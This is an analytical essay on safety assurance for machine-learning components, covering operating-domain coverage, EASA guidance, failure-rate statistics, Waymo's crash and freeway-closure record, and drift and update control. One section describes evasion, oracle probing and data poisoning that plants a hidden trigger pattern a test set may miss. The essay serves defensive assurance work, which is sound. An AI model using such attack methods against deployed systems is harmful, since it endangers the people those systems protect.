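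The method also uses only the parameters that people chose to record, and it does not examine the model. If the takeoff recordings lacked air temperature, the derived domain would lack it too. In the collision-avoidance tests, the recorded parameters were also the networks' inputs, so the mismatch that Ryan and McDermid describe was unlikely. A camera-based system would be a much harder test of whether recorded data can address that mismatch.

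### Ten conditions with five ranges each

A team that has named every relevant condition still has to account for their combinations. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A simulator running one combination a second would need 113 days to try each once, and nobody could fly that many real approaches.

Covering only pairs of conditions, as in the convoy trials, makes the task manageable. Ten conditions with five ranges each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of ranges, or 1,125 in all. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. Covering triples takes at least 125 tests, because the same conditions form 120 triples with 125 combinations each, or 15,000 in all. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that coverage of input combinations may be the only way to judge whether the tests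 of an autonomous system are adequate, because structural coverage fails for many learned components.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still leave out most combinations of three. Forty tests can include at most 4,800 of the 15,000 triples, or 32%, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only with snow, low sun and faded markings together.

One passed test is also weak evidence about the combination it covers. If the network fails on 5% of pictures with haze and a wet runway, one test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The testers would need 59 independent pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A condition missing from the list doesn't affect the coverage figure.

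Researchers disagree about whether coverage predicts errors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found a correlation between combination coverage and test error on images of handwritten digits, contradicting earlier critics. *M³-Test* (2026) cites later work in which greater coverage of a network's neurons did not reliably reveal more defects, so it judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. The two results concern different kinds of coverage, so both may be right. However, images of digits are much simpler than images of runways, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) questions whether one method of dividing up the inputs would work for more complex recognition systems.

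A worked example from DLR shows that even a large data set can cover little of an operating domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divided the five inputs of a vertical collision-avoidance system into ranges and got 55,296,000 combinations. They cut these to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advisory and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. Removing encounters that could not become a collision in the time available, and those in which the aircraft were moving apart, left 76,416. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%.

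The simulations were not designed for coverage, and the method's main benefit is a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests. But most of the reduction came from narrowing the scope. Even complete coverage would not show how the system handles another aircraft climbing or descending towards its own. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also debatable, because a wrong advisory could turn them back towards each other.

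Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a combination shows only that somebody tested it, not that the model behaves correctly there. They also accept that a network may represent two very different inputs as nearly the same, or two similar inputs as very different. They therefore concede a good part of the York argument, but they regard coverage of the written conditions and coverage of the model's internal representation as complementary.

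### Complete data and representative data

EASA wants test data to be complete and also representative, meaning that each condition should appear about as often as the ODD specifies. The DLR team measured this in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) by comparing the expected share of data in each range, P, with the observed share, Q. One of the team's measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the shares match.

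The data for the difference in altitude between the two aircraft were nearly complete, filling about 90% of the ranges, but they were badly unrepresentative. D was 1.04, and the team treats 0.5 or more as a failure. Most of the data came from aircraft within 500 feet of each other's altitude, while the expected distribution spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. But the data scored "good" on a second measure of the same mismatch, and the expected distribution was an assumption based on expert judgement. A company could get a different verdict by changing either the measure or the assumption, so it needs to justify both before anyone sees the data.

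EASA's MLEAP project examined the problem more broadly. For two years, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied speech transcription for air traffic control, detection of damage to aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. EASA published the findings in May 2024 as the *MLEAP Final Report*, but they are not an official EASA position. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and none of the methods it tested could isolate even some of them. It concluded that no method or tool is sufficient alone and that experts need to analyse the results carefully. Its experiments on numerical tables and images were encouraging, but those on speech data gave no helpful results.

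The consortium considered the difficulty inherent in the problem, because a team cannot objectively judge whether data are complete or representative without already knowing the full extent and distribution of what it is sampling. Teams seldom know this, which is a large part of why they collect data.

Completeness and representativeness also conflict, because developers have to include extra examples of rare cases for the model to learn them. Suppose one approach in 1,000 has snow along the runway. A representative set of 50,000 pictures would contain 50 with snow, perhaps too few to learn from. Raising this to 2,500 would make snow 50 times as common in the set as in service. For testing, the team can measure the error rates with and without snow and weight them by how often snow occurs in service, but this works only for conditions that somebody has labelled.

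MLEAP calls the ODD and the trained model the two "pillars" of data quality. Developers use the ODD to decide in advance what to collect, and the trained model's behaviour to find what to correct. This is fairly close to what Ryan and McDermid want, which suggests that the disagreement is over how much effort to put into each. MLEAP does not settle this question, and says much more scientific work is needed before practical solutions exist for more types of system.

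### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from failures in service, sorted by whether the written domain had included their cause. For the runway aid, investigators could use five groups:

| Cause of the failure | What a large number would suggest |
|---|---|
| The pilot used the aid outside its written limits | Operators need better monitors or training |
| The domain listed the conditions, but nobody had tested them together | Testers need better coverage of combinations |
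| The domain listed the conditions, and testers had tried them | The team needs more tests of each combination, or a better model |
| The domain omitted a condition that an expert could have named, such as snow | Teams need better ways of writing domains |
| Nobody could have named the cause without examining the model, as with the traffic cone | Ryan and McDermid are right about where to spend the effort |

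Hindsight could bias the sorting, because almost any cause seems easy to name once somebody has found it. The manufacturer would have to fix the written domain before service began, and people who had not written it should do the sorting. They would also need a sample of approaches on which the aid worked, for comparison. If half of all approaches at an airfield are hazy, finding that half the failures happened in haze would be little evidence that haze contributed to them.

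An easier check is possible before anything goes wrong. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that De Gelder and colleagues proposed for automated cars. The first is how much of the operating domain the recorded drives cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving fits the written catalogue of scenarios. A low figure on the second would show that the catalogue omits things that happen. A high figure would not refute the York argument, because an approach can fit "daylight, light haze" and still contain a pattern that makes the network fail.

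A sponsor could test that argument by giving two teams the same trained network and budget. One team would extend the written domain and collect pictures to match, and the other would probe the network. Both would then predict which of several thousand new approaches the network would get wrong. Ryan and McDermid report no such comparison, and neither do the DLR studies of coverage and recorded data.

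For now, DLR's drone flights over Cochstedt provide some evidence. Three conditions stated in plain language (altitude, speed and camera angle) accounted for much of the network's trouble there, more than one might expect from the York argument. They do not explain the mannequins it missed within the written limits. Sorting those misses by cause would be an easy place to start.

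## Whether test results can support the failure rates required

Even if everyone agreed on the operating domain and the test images matched it, testers would still have to show that the model fails rarely enough. A few hundred labelled images were enough to show that the DLR network missed 13% of the mannequins inside its written limits, but measuring a failure rate of one in ten million hours is much harder.

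Aviation's general principle is that failures with more severe effects must be less likely, and EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* keeps this principle for learned components. For large aeroplanes, a major failure condition, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which could kill a few people, and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, which could destroy the aircraft. Small private aircraft have more lenient targets.

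### How many failure-free hours each target needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The upper limit on *p* therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

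If each flight hour counts as one trial, the rule gives the following amounts of testing. The last column assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day.

| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 82 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

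A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would need nearly 475,000 hours instead of 300,000 to support the major target.

The rule also assumes that the test hours resemble real service, that the software stays the same throughout, and, less obviously, that somebody notices every failure. In haze, guidance that points slightly left of the runway looks like correct guidance, so testers need a more accurate source of position to compare it with. The rule's result does not hold under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

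Simulation can supply the test hours. A thousand computers, each running the simulation a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion simulated hours in about four months. But, as with the convoy's simulated drones, the result would be only as accurate as the simulation.

### The margin around a measured error rate

Most networks make some errors in testing, so their developers need an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for those errors. One way to get it is to add the margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the measured error rate. For 100,000 independent pictures and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 40 / 200,000), or about 0.43 percentage points, so a network that got 0.57% of the pictures wrong could have a true error rate of up to 1%.

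Halving this margin takes four times as many pictures, and reducing it to 10⁻⁵ would take about 18 billion. The rule of three needs far fewer because it applies only when there are no errors. With 100,000 pictures and no errors, it gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3 in 100,000, which is still three times 10⁻⁵.

An error rate per picture is also different from a failure rate per hour. A network that processes ten pictures a second handles 36,000 in an hour. If every error caused a major failure, the network could make only one error in about 3.6 billion pictures, and an error rate of 1% would be 36 million times too high. The rest of the system therefore has to prevent nearly all of the network's errors from causing major failures.

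EASA also accepts limits that developers calculate from the complexity of the model. The simplest extends the earlier calculation for a team that picks the best of fifty models, so that the margin holds for every model that training could have produced. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 8 bits, has 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With 100,000 pictures, the margin comes to more than 500 percentage points, which is useless. Theorists have found tighter limits, but EASA expects some margins to remain too large to accept. The applicant would then have to constrain the training further or change the design of the system.

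### EASA's nine steps

Aviation authorities don't ask for a failure probability for conventional software. For a learned component, however, EASA wants the model's performance figures to give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur if the safety assessment has to be quantitative.

EASA offers a nine-step way of getting there. The runway figures below are invented.

1. Describe exactly what goes into and comes out of the model, and what ordinary code does before and after it. Here the network finds the runway's corners in one picture, and ordinary code compares five successive pictures.
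2. List the ways in which the ML constituent can fail. It might find no runway, or it might report the runway well to one side of its true position.
3. Choose metrics that reflect those failures, and make a first estimate of the thresholds that safety requires. The team counts pictures in which the sideways error exceeds 20 metres.
4. Turn the measured performance into a probability. The network makes this error in 570 of 100,000 independent test pictures, or 0.57%.
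5. Calculate a limit on generalisation and set a margin from it. The margin is 0.43 points.
6. Recalculate the probability with the margin included. It is now 1%.
7. Work out how the later processing changes that probability. The display shows a wrong position only if all five pictures agree on it.
8. Study the cases with unusually large errors and find remedies. If they cluster on wet runways under a low sun, the team might restrict the aid's use or add a monitor.
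9. Write the resulting safety requirements. One might be that the display must stay blank until five pictures agree.

The third step is probably the most useful, because it makes the team define the error that could hurt somebody before it reports a score. The fourth to sixth steps are less well founded. EASA itself notes that the resulting errors are averages over all inputs, and says the link between probability in machine learning and safety analysis needs further investigation.

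In its calculation, the team must also allow for the randomness that sensor noise and careless labels leave in the data (aleatory uncertainty). EASA leaves gaps in the training data or in the ODD, which reflect a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), to its learning assurance objectives. The final probability may therefore leave out a condition that nobody thought to include, however carefully the team follows the nine steps.

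### Errors that last for several pictures

The seventh step can change the answer more than all the others combined. Even a mediocre network that is wrong on 1% of pictures would have only a 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, chance of getting five in a row wrong if its errors were independent.

Successive pictures of the same runway are seldom independent, though. A snowbank that looks like the runway's edge will still be there a fifth of a second later. If each picture has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, and one error in a hundred has a cause that persists through all five pictures, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. That is a million times higher than the 10⁻¹⁰ expected if the errors were independent.

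Using more pictures doesn't help with such errors. Ten independent pictures would reduce the calculated chance to 10⁻²⁰, but if the snow bank causes the network to err throughout the approach, the real chance stays at 10⁻⁴. The later processing is very effective at removing brief errors but removes almost none of the lasting ones.

Testers have to use whole approaches to find out how many errors last. Each approach counts as roughly one trial, however many pictures it contains. Showing that lasting errors affect fewer than one approach in 10,000 takes about 30,000 varied approaches without such an error. If an average flight lasts an hour and includes one approach, showing that the system meets the major target takes 300,000 such approaches, the same number that the rule of three gave before the processing was added.

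The same problem affects the margin in the fifth step. If the 100,000 test pictures came from 500 landings, and the pictures within each landing tended to be right or wrong together, the team would have closer to 500 independent samples than 100,000. The margin would then be about 6 percentage points instead of 0.43.

### Weighting errors by how people use the system

Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from the operational profile. The team, based mainly at the University of Liverpool and including two Dstl researchers, defines the probability of misclassification per random input as

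λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) is 1 if the model classifies it wrongly and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of that input in real use. λ is the model's error rate, with each error weighted by how often its input occurs.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. The same network serves two airfields, and only the weather differs.

| Conditions | Network's error rate | Share of pictures, lowland airfield | Share of pictures, mountain airfield |
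|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 80% |
| Haze | 2% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Snow | 40% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | | 0.33% | 4.3% |

A model's reliability therefore depends on how it is used, and a change in the ConOps can multiply the error rate by 13 without any change to the model. Snow adds only 0.04 percentage points to the lowland error rate, so a buyer who saw only that overall rate would not learn that the network fails on 40% of snowy pictures.

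The buyer would learn little from more pictures taken at the lowland airfield. A representative set of 100,000 would include about 100 with snow. Even if the network got all 100 right, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 3% on its error rate in snow.

Nobody can evaluate the integral directly for a camera, because there are too many possible images. Dong and colleagues estimate the operational profile from a collected data set. For each image in the set, they estimate the share of slightly altered versions that the model gets wrong. They then weight these shares by the profile and combine them into an estimate of λ with a confidence limit.

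The altered pictures need correct labels, because a model that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust but unreliable. Labelling them all by hand would defeat the purpose, so the team relies on an observation by other researchers, called *r*-separation. In the image data sets those researchers studied, real pictures of different classes were at least 2*r* apart, where *r* was normally three to seven times the size of the alterations that robustness tests use. A slightly altered picture of a dog should therefore still count as a dog.

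The required value of λ comes from analysing the whole system. Specialists look for hazards by asking what would happen if, say, a command came too late or a reading were too high. They then draw fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident, and use them to divide the tolerable risk among the components. Only errors that affect safety should count towards the model's share of that risk.

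This makes the claim much clearer than a plain accuracy score, but the claim depends on strong assumptions. The definition of λ assumes that successive inputs are independent, and the five runway pictures are not. The data set has to represent real use, including its rare conditions. The local tests also add less evidence than their number suggests, because ten thousand small alterations of one clear picture provide no information about performance in snow. *r*-separation was found in certain sets of labelled images, so a team would have to check it again for a task like locating corners.

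The team applied its approach to standard image sets, a simulated underwater vehicle, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare task, and published its code, data and results. These case studies show that engineers can connect a hazard analysis to tests of a single network. Someone would have to compare the estimated λ with the failures in a very long service record to find out whether it is accurate at the failure rates aviation requires.

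### Waymo's streets and freeways

Driverless taxis now have such a record. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. About 3 crashes caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

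At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, the cars drove for about 13.6 million hours and had an injury crash about every 74,000 hours. This is slightly more often than aviation's target for major failures allows, though the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. The record is long enough to give a good estimate of a rate near 10⁻⁵ per hour, but even a crash-free record of that length would not support a claim of 10⁻⁷. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

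The comparison involves some judgement. Waymo raises the human figures because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and it adjusts them for the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day. Outside researchers agree on the direction of the difference, however. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) matched federal reports of driverless crashes with state police records. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives their overall result as 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report.

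That study covered about 50 million miles, and the results varied widely between cities. According to Carrier Management (2026), the crash rate compared with human drivers was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Officials considering the service would want to know which of these cities theirs most resembles.

Waymo reported a different problem on freeways in a recall filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zones, or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their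 software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department found that earlier corrections had not stopped the "recurrent incursions". Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and said nobody had been hurt.

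The good record is compatible with the ban. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles. Even if the comparison had included freeways, an incursion without a collision would not have counted toward the crash rate.

Suppose a car meets an active closure once in 20,000 freeway miles, enters one in ten of the closures it meets, and injures somebody in one of every 50 incursions. A million miles would include 50 closures, five incursions and 0.1 injuries, which would be hard to notice against a rate of 0.67 injuries per million miles. But a road crew would face a 1 in 500 chance of an injury each time one of these cars reached its closure.

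The seven cars in May also show that a fleet's failures can cluster, because the recalled cars all had the same defect, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. Several thousand cars therefore provide much less independent evidence about an unusual situation than several thousand drivers would.

Testing a rare condition directly takes far less driving than waiting for it to occur. If Waymo set up 300 varied closures and its cars entered none of them, the rule of three would put the incursion rate below 1% per closure. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Waymo knew about closures after April, but the incursions in November suggest that the tests of its corrections did not include enough kinds of closure.

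Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so earlier versions drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that dividing them by version would leave too few per version for firm conclusions. Waymo also says that it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

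### Reducing what the tests have to prove

Nobody seriously proposes to fly 3 billion test hours, and defenders of learned components have several replies to the arithmetic. One is that testers usually know something about the system before they start. Suppose that, after reviewing the runway aid's development, engineers believe there is a 10% chance it has a flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 hours, and that otherwise it fails once in 10 million. A flawed aid would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure, so after such a test the chance of a flaw drops to about 0.6%. The engineers now have considerable confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, after a thousandth of the test hours the table gives for that rate.

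The weakness of this reply is that the engineers started with only two possibilities. An aid that fails once in a million hours would have a 97% chance of passing the same test, so the test can hardly distinguish it from the better one. Any confidence that the aid is not in between comes entirely from the engineers' earlier evidence. Dong and colleagues say such prior knowledge is quite hard to gather for machine learning, and hope that local robustness tests can supply some of it. The reply is stronger for conventional software, because systems built with its development methods have been in service for decades.

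Developers can also choose less critical functions, as EASA's present limit of Level C requires. If the owners can tolerate a failure once in 1,000 hours, 3,000 failure-free hours are enough, and a small fleet could fly them in a month. This is the most convincing reply because it lowers the reliability that tests must demonstrate and requires no new assumption about the model. It doesn't help people who want to use machine learning where failures are hazardous.

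Redundancy splits a strict failure-rate target into looser ones that take fewer trials to test. It takes thousands of trials to test a network to one error in 1,000 approaches and a separate check to one miss in 10,000, but millions to test the combination to one failure in 10 million. The parts have to fail independently, as with the layers at the water works, and EASA tells applicants to check that duplicated items have uncorrelated errors.

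Testing whether two networks make errors independently is practical when errors are common. If two networks are each wrong on 1% of 100,000 pictures and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about ten of the same pictures. If both are wrong on 200, the second network is right on only 80% of the pictures the first gets wrong. When errors are very rare, there are too few to compare, and the engineers have to use the design to argue that the errors are independent.

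Finally, operators can introduce a system in stages and use the service hours as further evidence. After *n* hours without a failure, by the rule of three, the chance of a failure in the next *n*/100 hours is at most about 3%. A fleet can therefore grow in small steps with limited risk at each. This requires monitoring, and EASA wants applicants to decide in advance which data to record and which thresholds should prompt action. It also expects them to update the original safety assessment with what they find.

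Staged use still exposes people to a risk that nobody has fully measured. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing driverless cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. This argument for early use is good where the existing risk is high, as on the roads, but weaker for an airliner, which is already very safe without the new component.

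The count also applies only to the conditions in which the hours accumulated. Waymo had driven many millions of miles on city streets before it offered freeway rides in California in November 2025, but those miles were little help in predicting how its cars would respond to a closed lane at freeway speed.

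## Whether the evidence survives an attack or an update

Test results and service records give a failure rate for one version of a system, on inputs that were not chosen to make it fail. That rate may no longer apply if an attacker chooses the inputs or an update changes the software.

### What each kind of attack undermines

EASA asks applicants to consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks, each of which weakens a different item of safety evidence. Evasion weakens the evidence from the measured error rate. The dosing model's testers used readings that resemble the river's, so their result covers ordinary storms and fouled sensors, but not readings that an attacker has adjusted, each within the sensor's normal error, until the model proposes too little chlorine.

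Poisoning weakens the evidence that the training data are sound and can also make the test score misleading. An attacker who alters some of the data can make the model behave normally except when a particular pattern appears in its input. If the test set never contains that pattern, the poisoned model may score as well as a clean one.

The repeated queries of an oracle attack may do no immediate harm, but they make rare weaknesses easy to find. If the dosing model gives a harmful answer to one combination of readings in 100,000, someone with a copy of the model could try a million combinations in about 17 minutes, at 1,000 a second, and expect to find about ten harmful answers. EASA warns that such probing can help an attacker prepare evasion, poisoning or model extraction attacks, so the potential harm goes beyond lost intellectual property.

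An average failure rate weights each failure by how often its input occurs in normal use, but an attacker can choose the inputs. If they can produce one failing input whenever they like, they can send only that input, and the failure rate becomes 100% however low the average was.

Some attackers have less control and can't make any input more than *k* times as common as usual, so the failure rate under attack is at most *k* times the average. A vandal who tips soil into the river might make muddy readings 100 times as common, which would raise a failure rate of one in 100,000 to at most one in 1,000. An intruder who can write the sensor values directly has no such limit. So before the safety engineers can use their own failure rate, they need evidence from the security team about who can reach the sensors.

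A hard limit survives an attack better. The controller enforces the limit of 3 milligrams per litre regardless of which inputs reach the model, so an attacker can't defeat it by evasion and would have to alter the controller.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Experiments with physical objects show how badly a model can fail under attack and how much the rest of the system matters. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it for a network that classifies signs. The network gave the researchers' chosen wrong answer for 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Comparing successive frames would be a poor defence against such persistent errors.

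The network in that experiment was a research model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in cars already on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One probable reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attack that hides a sign has to prevent every detection throughout the approach.

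The second study is good evidence for testing whole systems, since a test of the network alone would have exaggerated the danger. It is much weaker evidence that the cars are secure, because the researchers used attacks designed by others for other models, and future attackers can take the memory into account. The memory may even help an attacker who wants a car to detect a false sign, because one wrong detection could be enough.

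### Three conflicts at the water works

Once safety evidence depends on security, safety and security requirements can conflict. Menon and Vidalis list such conflicts for each stage of a system's life, from choosing components to responding to an incident. They suggest settling a conflict in favour of one discipline and adding a layer of protection for the other. They had not yet tried this in a case study, and it works only where another layer is available.

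British law doesn't settle the conflicts either. Safety risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, but operators of essential services must take security measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", guided by the organisation's own appetite for risk. The owners of the water works would therefore have to name the person who decides.

Safety and security teams most often conflict over patches. Suppose a supplier releases an urgent fix for the computer that runs the dosing model. The security team wants to install it that day because the flaw is public, but the safety engineers want to revalidate the system first, since even a change in how the computer rounds numbers could alter some doses.

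They can do much of this quickly by comparing versions. If the old and new software propose identical doses for 20,000 stored readings, the rule of three puts their rate of disagreement on similar readings below 0.015%. That hardly affects a claim that the model proposes at most one harmful dose in 1,000. A claim of one in 100,000 would need at least 300,000 identical results, or about three years of readings, but a computer could process them in minutes. Alarms and response times need separate tests.

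The works manager should decide, because either choice lowers one team's risk and raises the other's. The security team would report whether outsiders can reach the flaw and whether anyone is exploiting it. The safety engineers would bring the comparison and the record of how well operators dose from the printed chart. If that record is good, the manager can disconnect the model, return to the chart and let the engineers finish testing. A flaw in the controller is much harder to handle, because the works needs the controller whether or not the model is running.

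Shutdown causes a different conflict. The safety function stops water leaving the works when the final analyser reports too much or too little chlorine, so an attacker who wants the town to run dry only has to falsify that reading. If the town's reservoirs hold 12 hours' supply, shutdown is a safe state for about that long. After that, hospitals and fire crews lose water, and falling pressure can let dirty water into leaking pipes.

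The FBI (2026) recommends in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* that organisations configure their systems to isolate affected machines and revoke stolen credentials automatically, with people reviewing the action afterwards. However, Menon and Vidalis point out that quarantining one part of a larger system is not necessarily fail-safe, and that an abrupt shutdown can prevent the system from degrading gradually. Dstl gives the example of a military aircraft, where degrading the pilot's information could endanger the pilot and make the aircraft easier to shoot down.

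At the works, the process engineer and the security lead could agree in advance which machines may disconnect automatically. The model's computer is a good candidate because operators have the chart. The final analyser should stay connected because it provides the only continuous measurement of the treated water. To provide evidence for the list, staff would disconnect each machine in a drill while operators try to keep the chlorine within its limits. During a real alarm, the shift supervisor would decide how long to stop the supply, using a hand-held chlorine test that is not connected to the network. Before restarting, the security team would have to show that the controller's program matches the approved copy.

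Security staff sometimes let an attack continue, to protect more valuable systems or to learn about the attacker. Menon and Vidalis contrast this with safety practice, where letting harm continue has no benefit. The supervisor therefore needs authority to end such an operation as soon as it could affect the water.

The third conflict is over diagnostic information. Operators are more likely to catch a bad dose if they can see the readings behind it and the model's uncertainty, and engineers need detailed logs to investigate errors, but the same information helps anyone probing the model. The safety lead could decide what the control-room screen shows, based on a trial with deliberately wrong doses. If operators rejected 85% of the wrong doses with the details and 60% without them, hiding the details would be hard to justify. The security lead could decide who else may read the logs or query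 the model, after asking a tester to measure how much the logs speed up the search for a harmful input.

### Detecting drift in service

Evidence can also become outdated without an attack or a model update. Adding a second river intake changes the inputs to the dosing model, which engineers call covariate drift. Concept drift occurs when the right dose changes for the same inputs, for example because the works switches to a new coagulant. A monitor that compares readings with the training data may detect the new intake but will probably miss the new coagulant, because the readings of the incoming water stay the same. To detect that change, the works has to compare the model's proposed doses with the quality of the treated water.

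Ordinary computer monitoring is little help in detecting a model's decline. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) notes that a model can get worse without any obvious failure while processor and memory use stay normal.

EASA has two objectives for this period. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record in service to detect trends that reduce the safety margin and to check whether the design assumptions still hold, especially those about the ODD. For the runway aid, these data might include the brightness of each image, every withdrawal of guidance, and every approach on which the guidance disagreed with another source of position.

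Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before service begins. EASA wants the data to include near misses as well as accidents, and to be detailed enough for engineers to find and correct the root cause. For aircraft, it suggests building on certification maintenance requirements, checks that operators must repeat at set intervals as a condition of the aircraft's approval. If the data show an unsafe condition, the authority can order a correction and set a deadline.

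A short evaluation period can miss a large rise in the error rate. Suppose the runway aid makes a large error on one approach in 1,000, and drift doubles that rate. Over 1,000 approaches, the manufacturer would expect two errors instead of one. A threshold of four errors would give a false alarm about 2% of the time but miss the doubling about 86% of the time. Over 10,000 approaches, a threshold of 16 errors would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect the doubling about 84% of the time.

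A small fleet might need years to fly 10,000 approaches, so it helps to record the inputs as well as the errors. Large errors are rare, but every image adds information about brightness and haze. Monitoring these trends is meant to reveal gradual change, though, and an attacker who needs only one bad approach would not noticeably shift the averages.

Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a new model to which the old test results do not apply. Retraining can also introduce errors. If the works retrains on the doses its operators accepted, and they usually accept whatever the model proposes, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes as correct answers. An intruder who can alter the stored readings could also poison the next version.

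Reusing a test set also makes the scores less certain. After four years of monthly retraining, the works would have judged 48 versions on the same data. The margin around the score must then be wide enough to cover all of them, as it must when a team picks the best of fifty models. It should be wider still if the developers used earlier results to improve later versions. Fresh test data avoid this problem and are more likely to reflect the river as it is now.

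### Agreeing on changes in advance

Requiring full approval for every new version would discourage owners from correcting a model that has drifted. One proposal is to approve a range of changes, and the method for testing them, along with the original system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. Its December 2024 guidance describes a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies the changes it intends to make to a model, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects could be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes within it without a new application for each.

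A plan for the dosing model might permit retraining every three months on readings from the existing river intake, with the same inputs and the same range of doses. Each new version would have to pass tests on recent storms, and the works would keep the previous version ready. The plan would not cover a new intake.

When the model changes, some claims in the original safety case remain valid and others need new evidence. The controller still blocks excessive doses because it has not changed. The claim about how often the model proposes a harmful dose needs a new test after each change, using the method and pass mark in the plan.

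Such a plan could easily overlook the claim that operators notice harmful proposals. The original trial showed that they could catch the old model's mistakes. A new version might make fewer mistakes but make them in muddy water instead of clear, when the operators are busiest. Its test score would improve, but operators would catch its mistakes less reliably. The plan therefore needs a rule for when to repeat the operator trial, such as whenever the kinds of error change noticeably.

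Advance agreement also works better for planned improvements than for security emergencies, because nobody can describe a vulnerability before it is found. But the plan could allow the works to install a patch the same day if it leaves every dose unchanged on a fixed set of stored readings, and require a fuller review of any other patch.

A related proposal is to update the evidence along with the system. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes linking operational data to the claims in a safety case, so that engineers can revise their confidence in a claim as conditions change. Nirujan and colleagues describe newer pipelines that automatically check each update against written rules and block it if the model misses a safety threshold or has no verifiable record of its origin.

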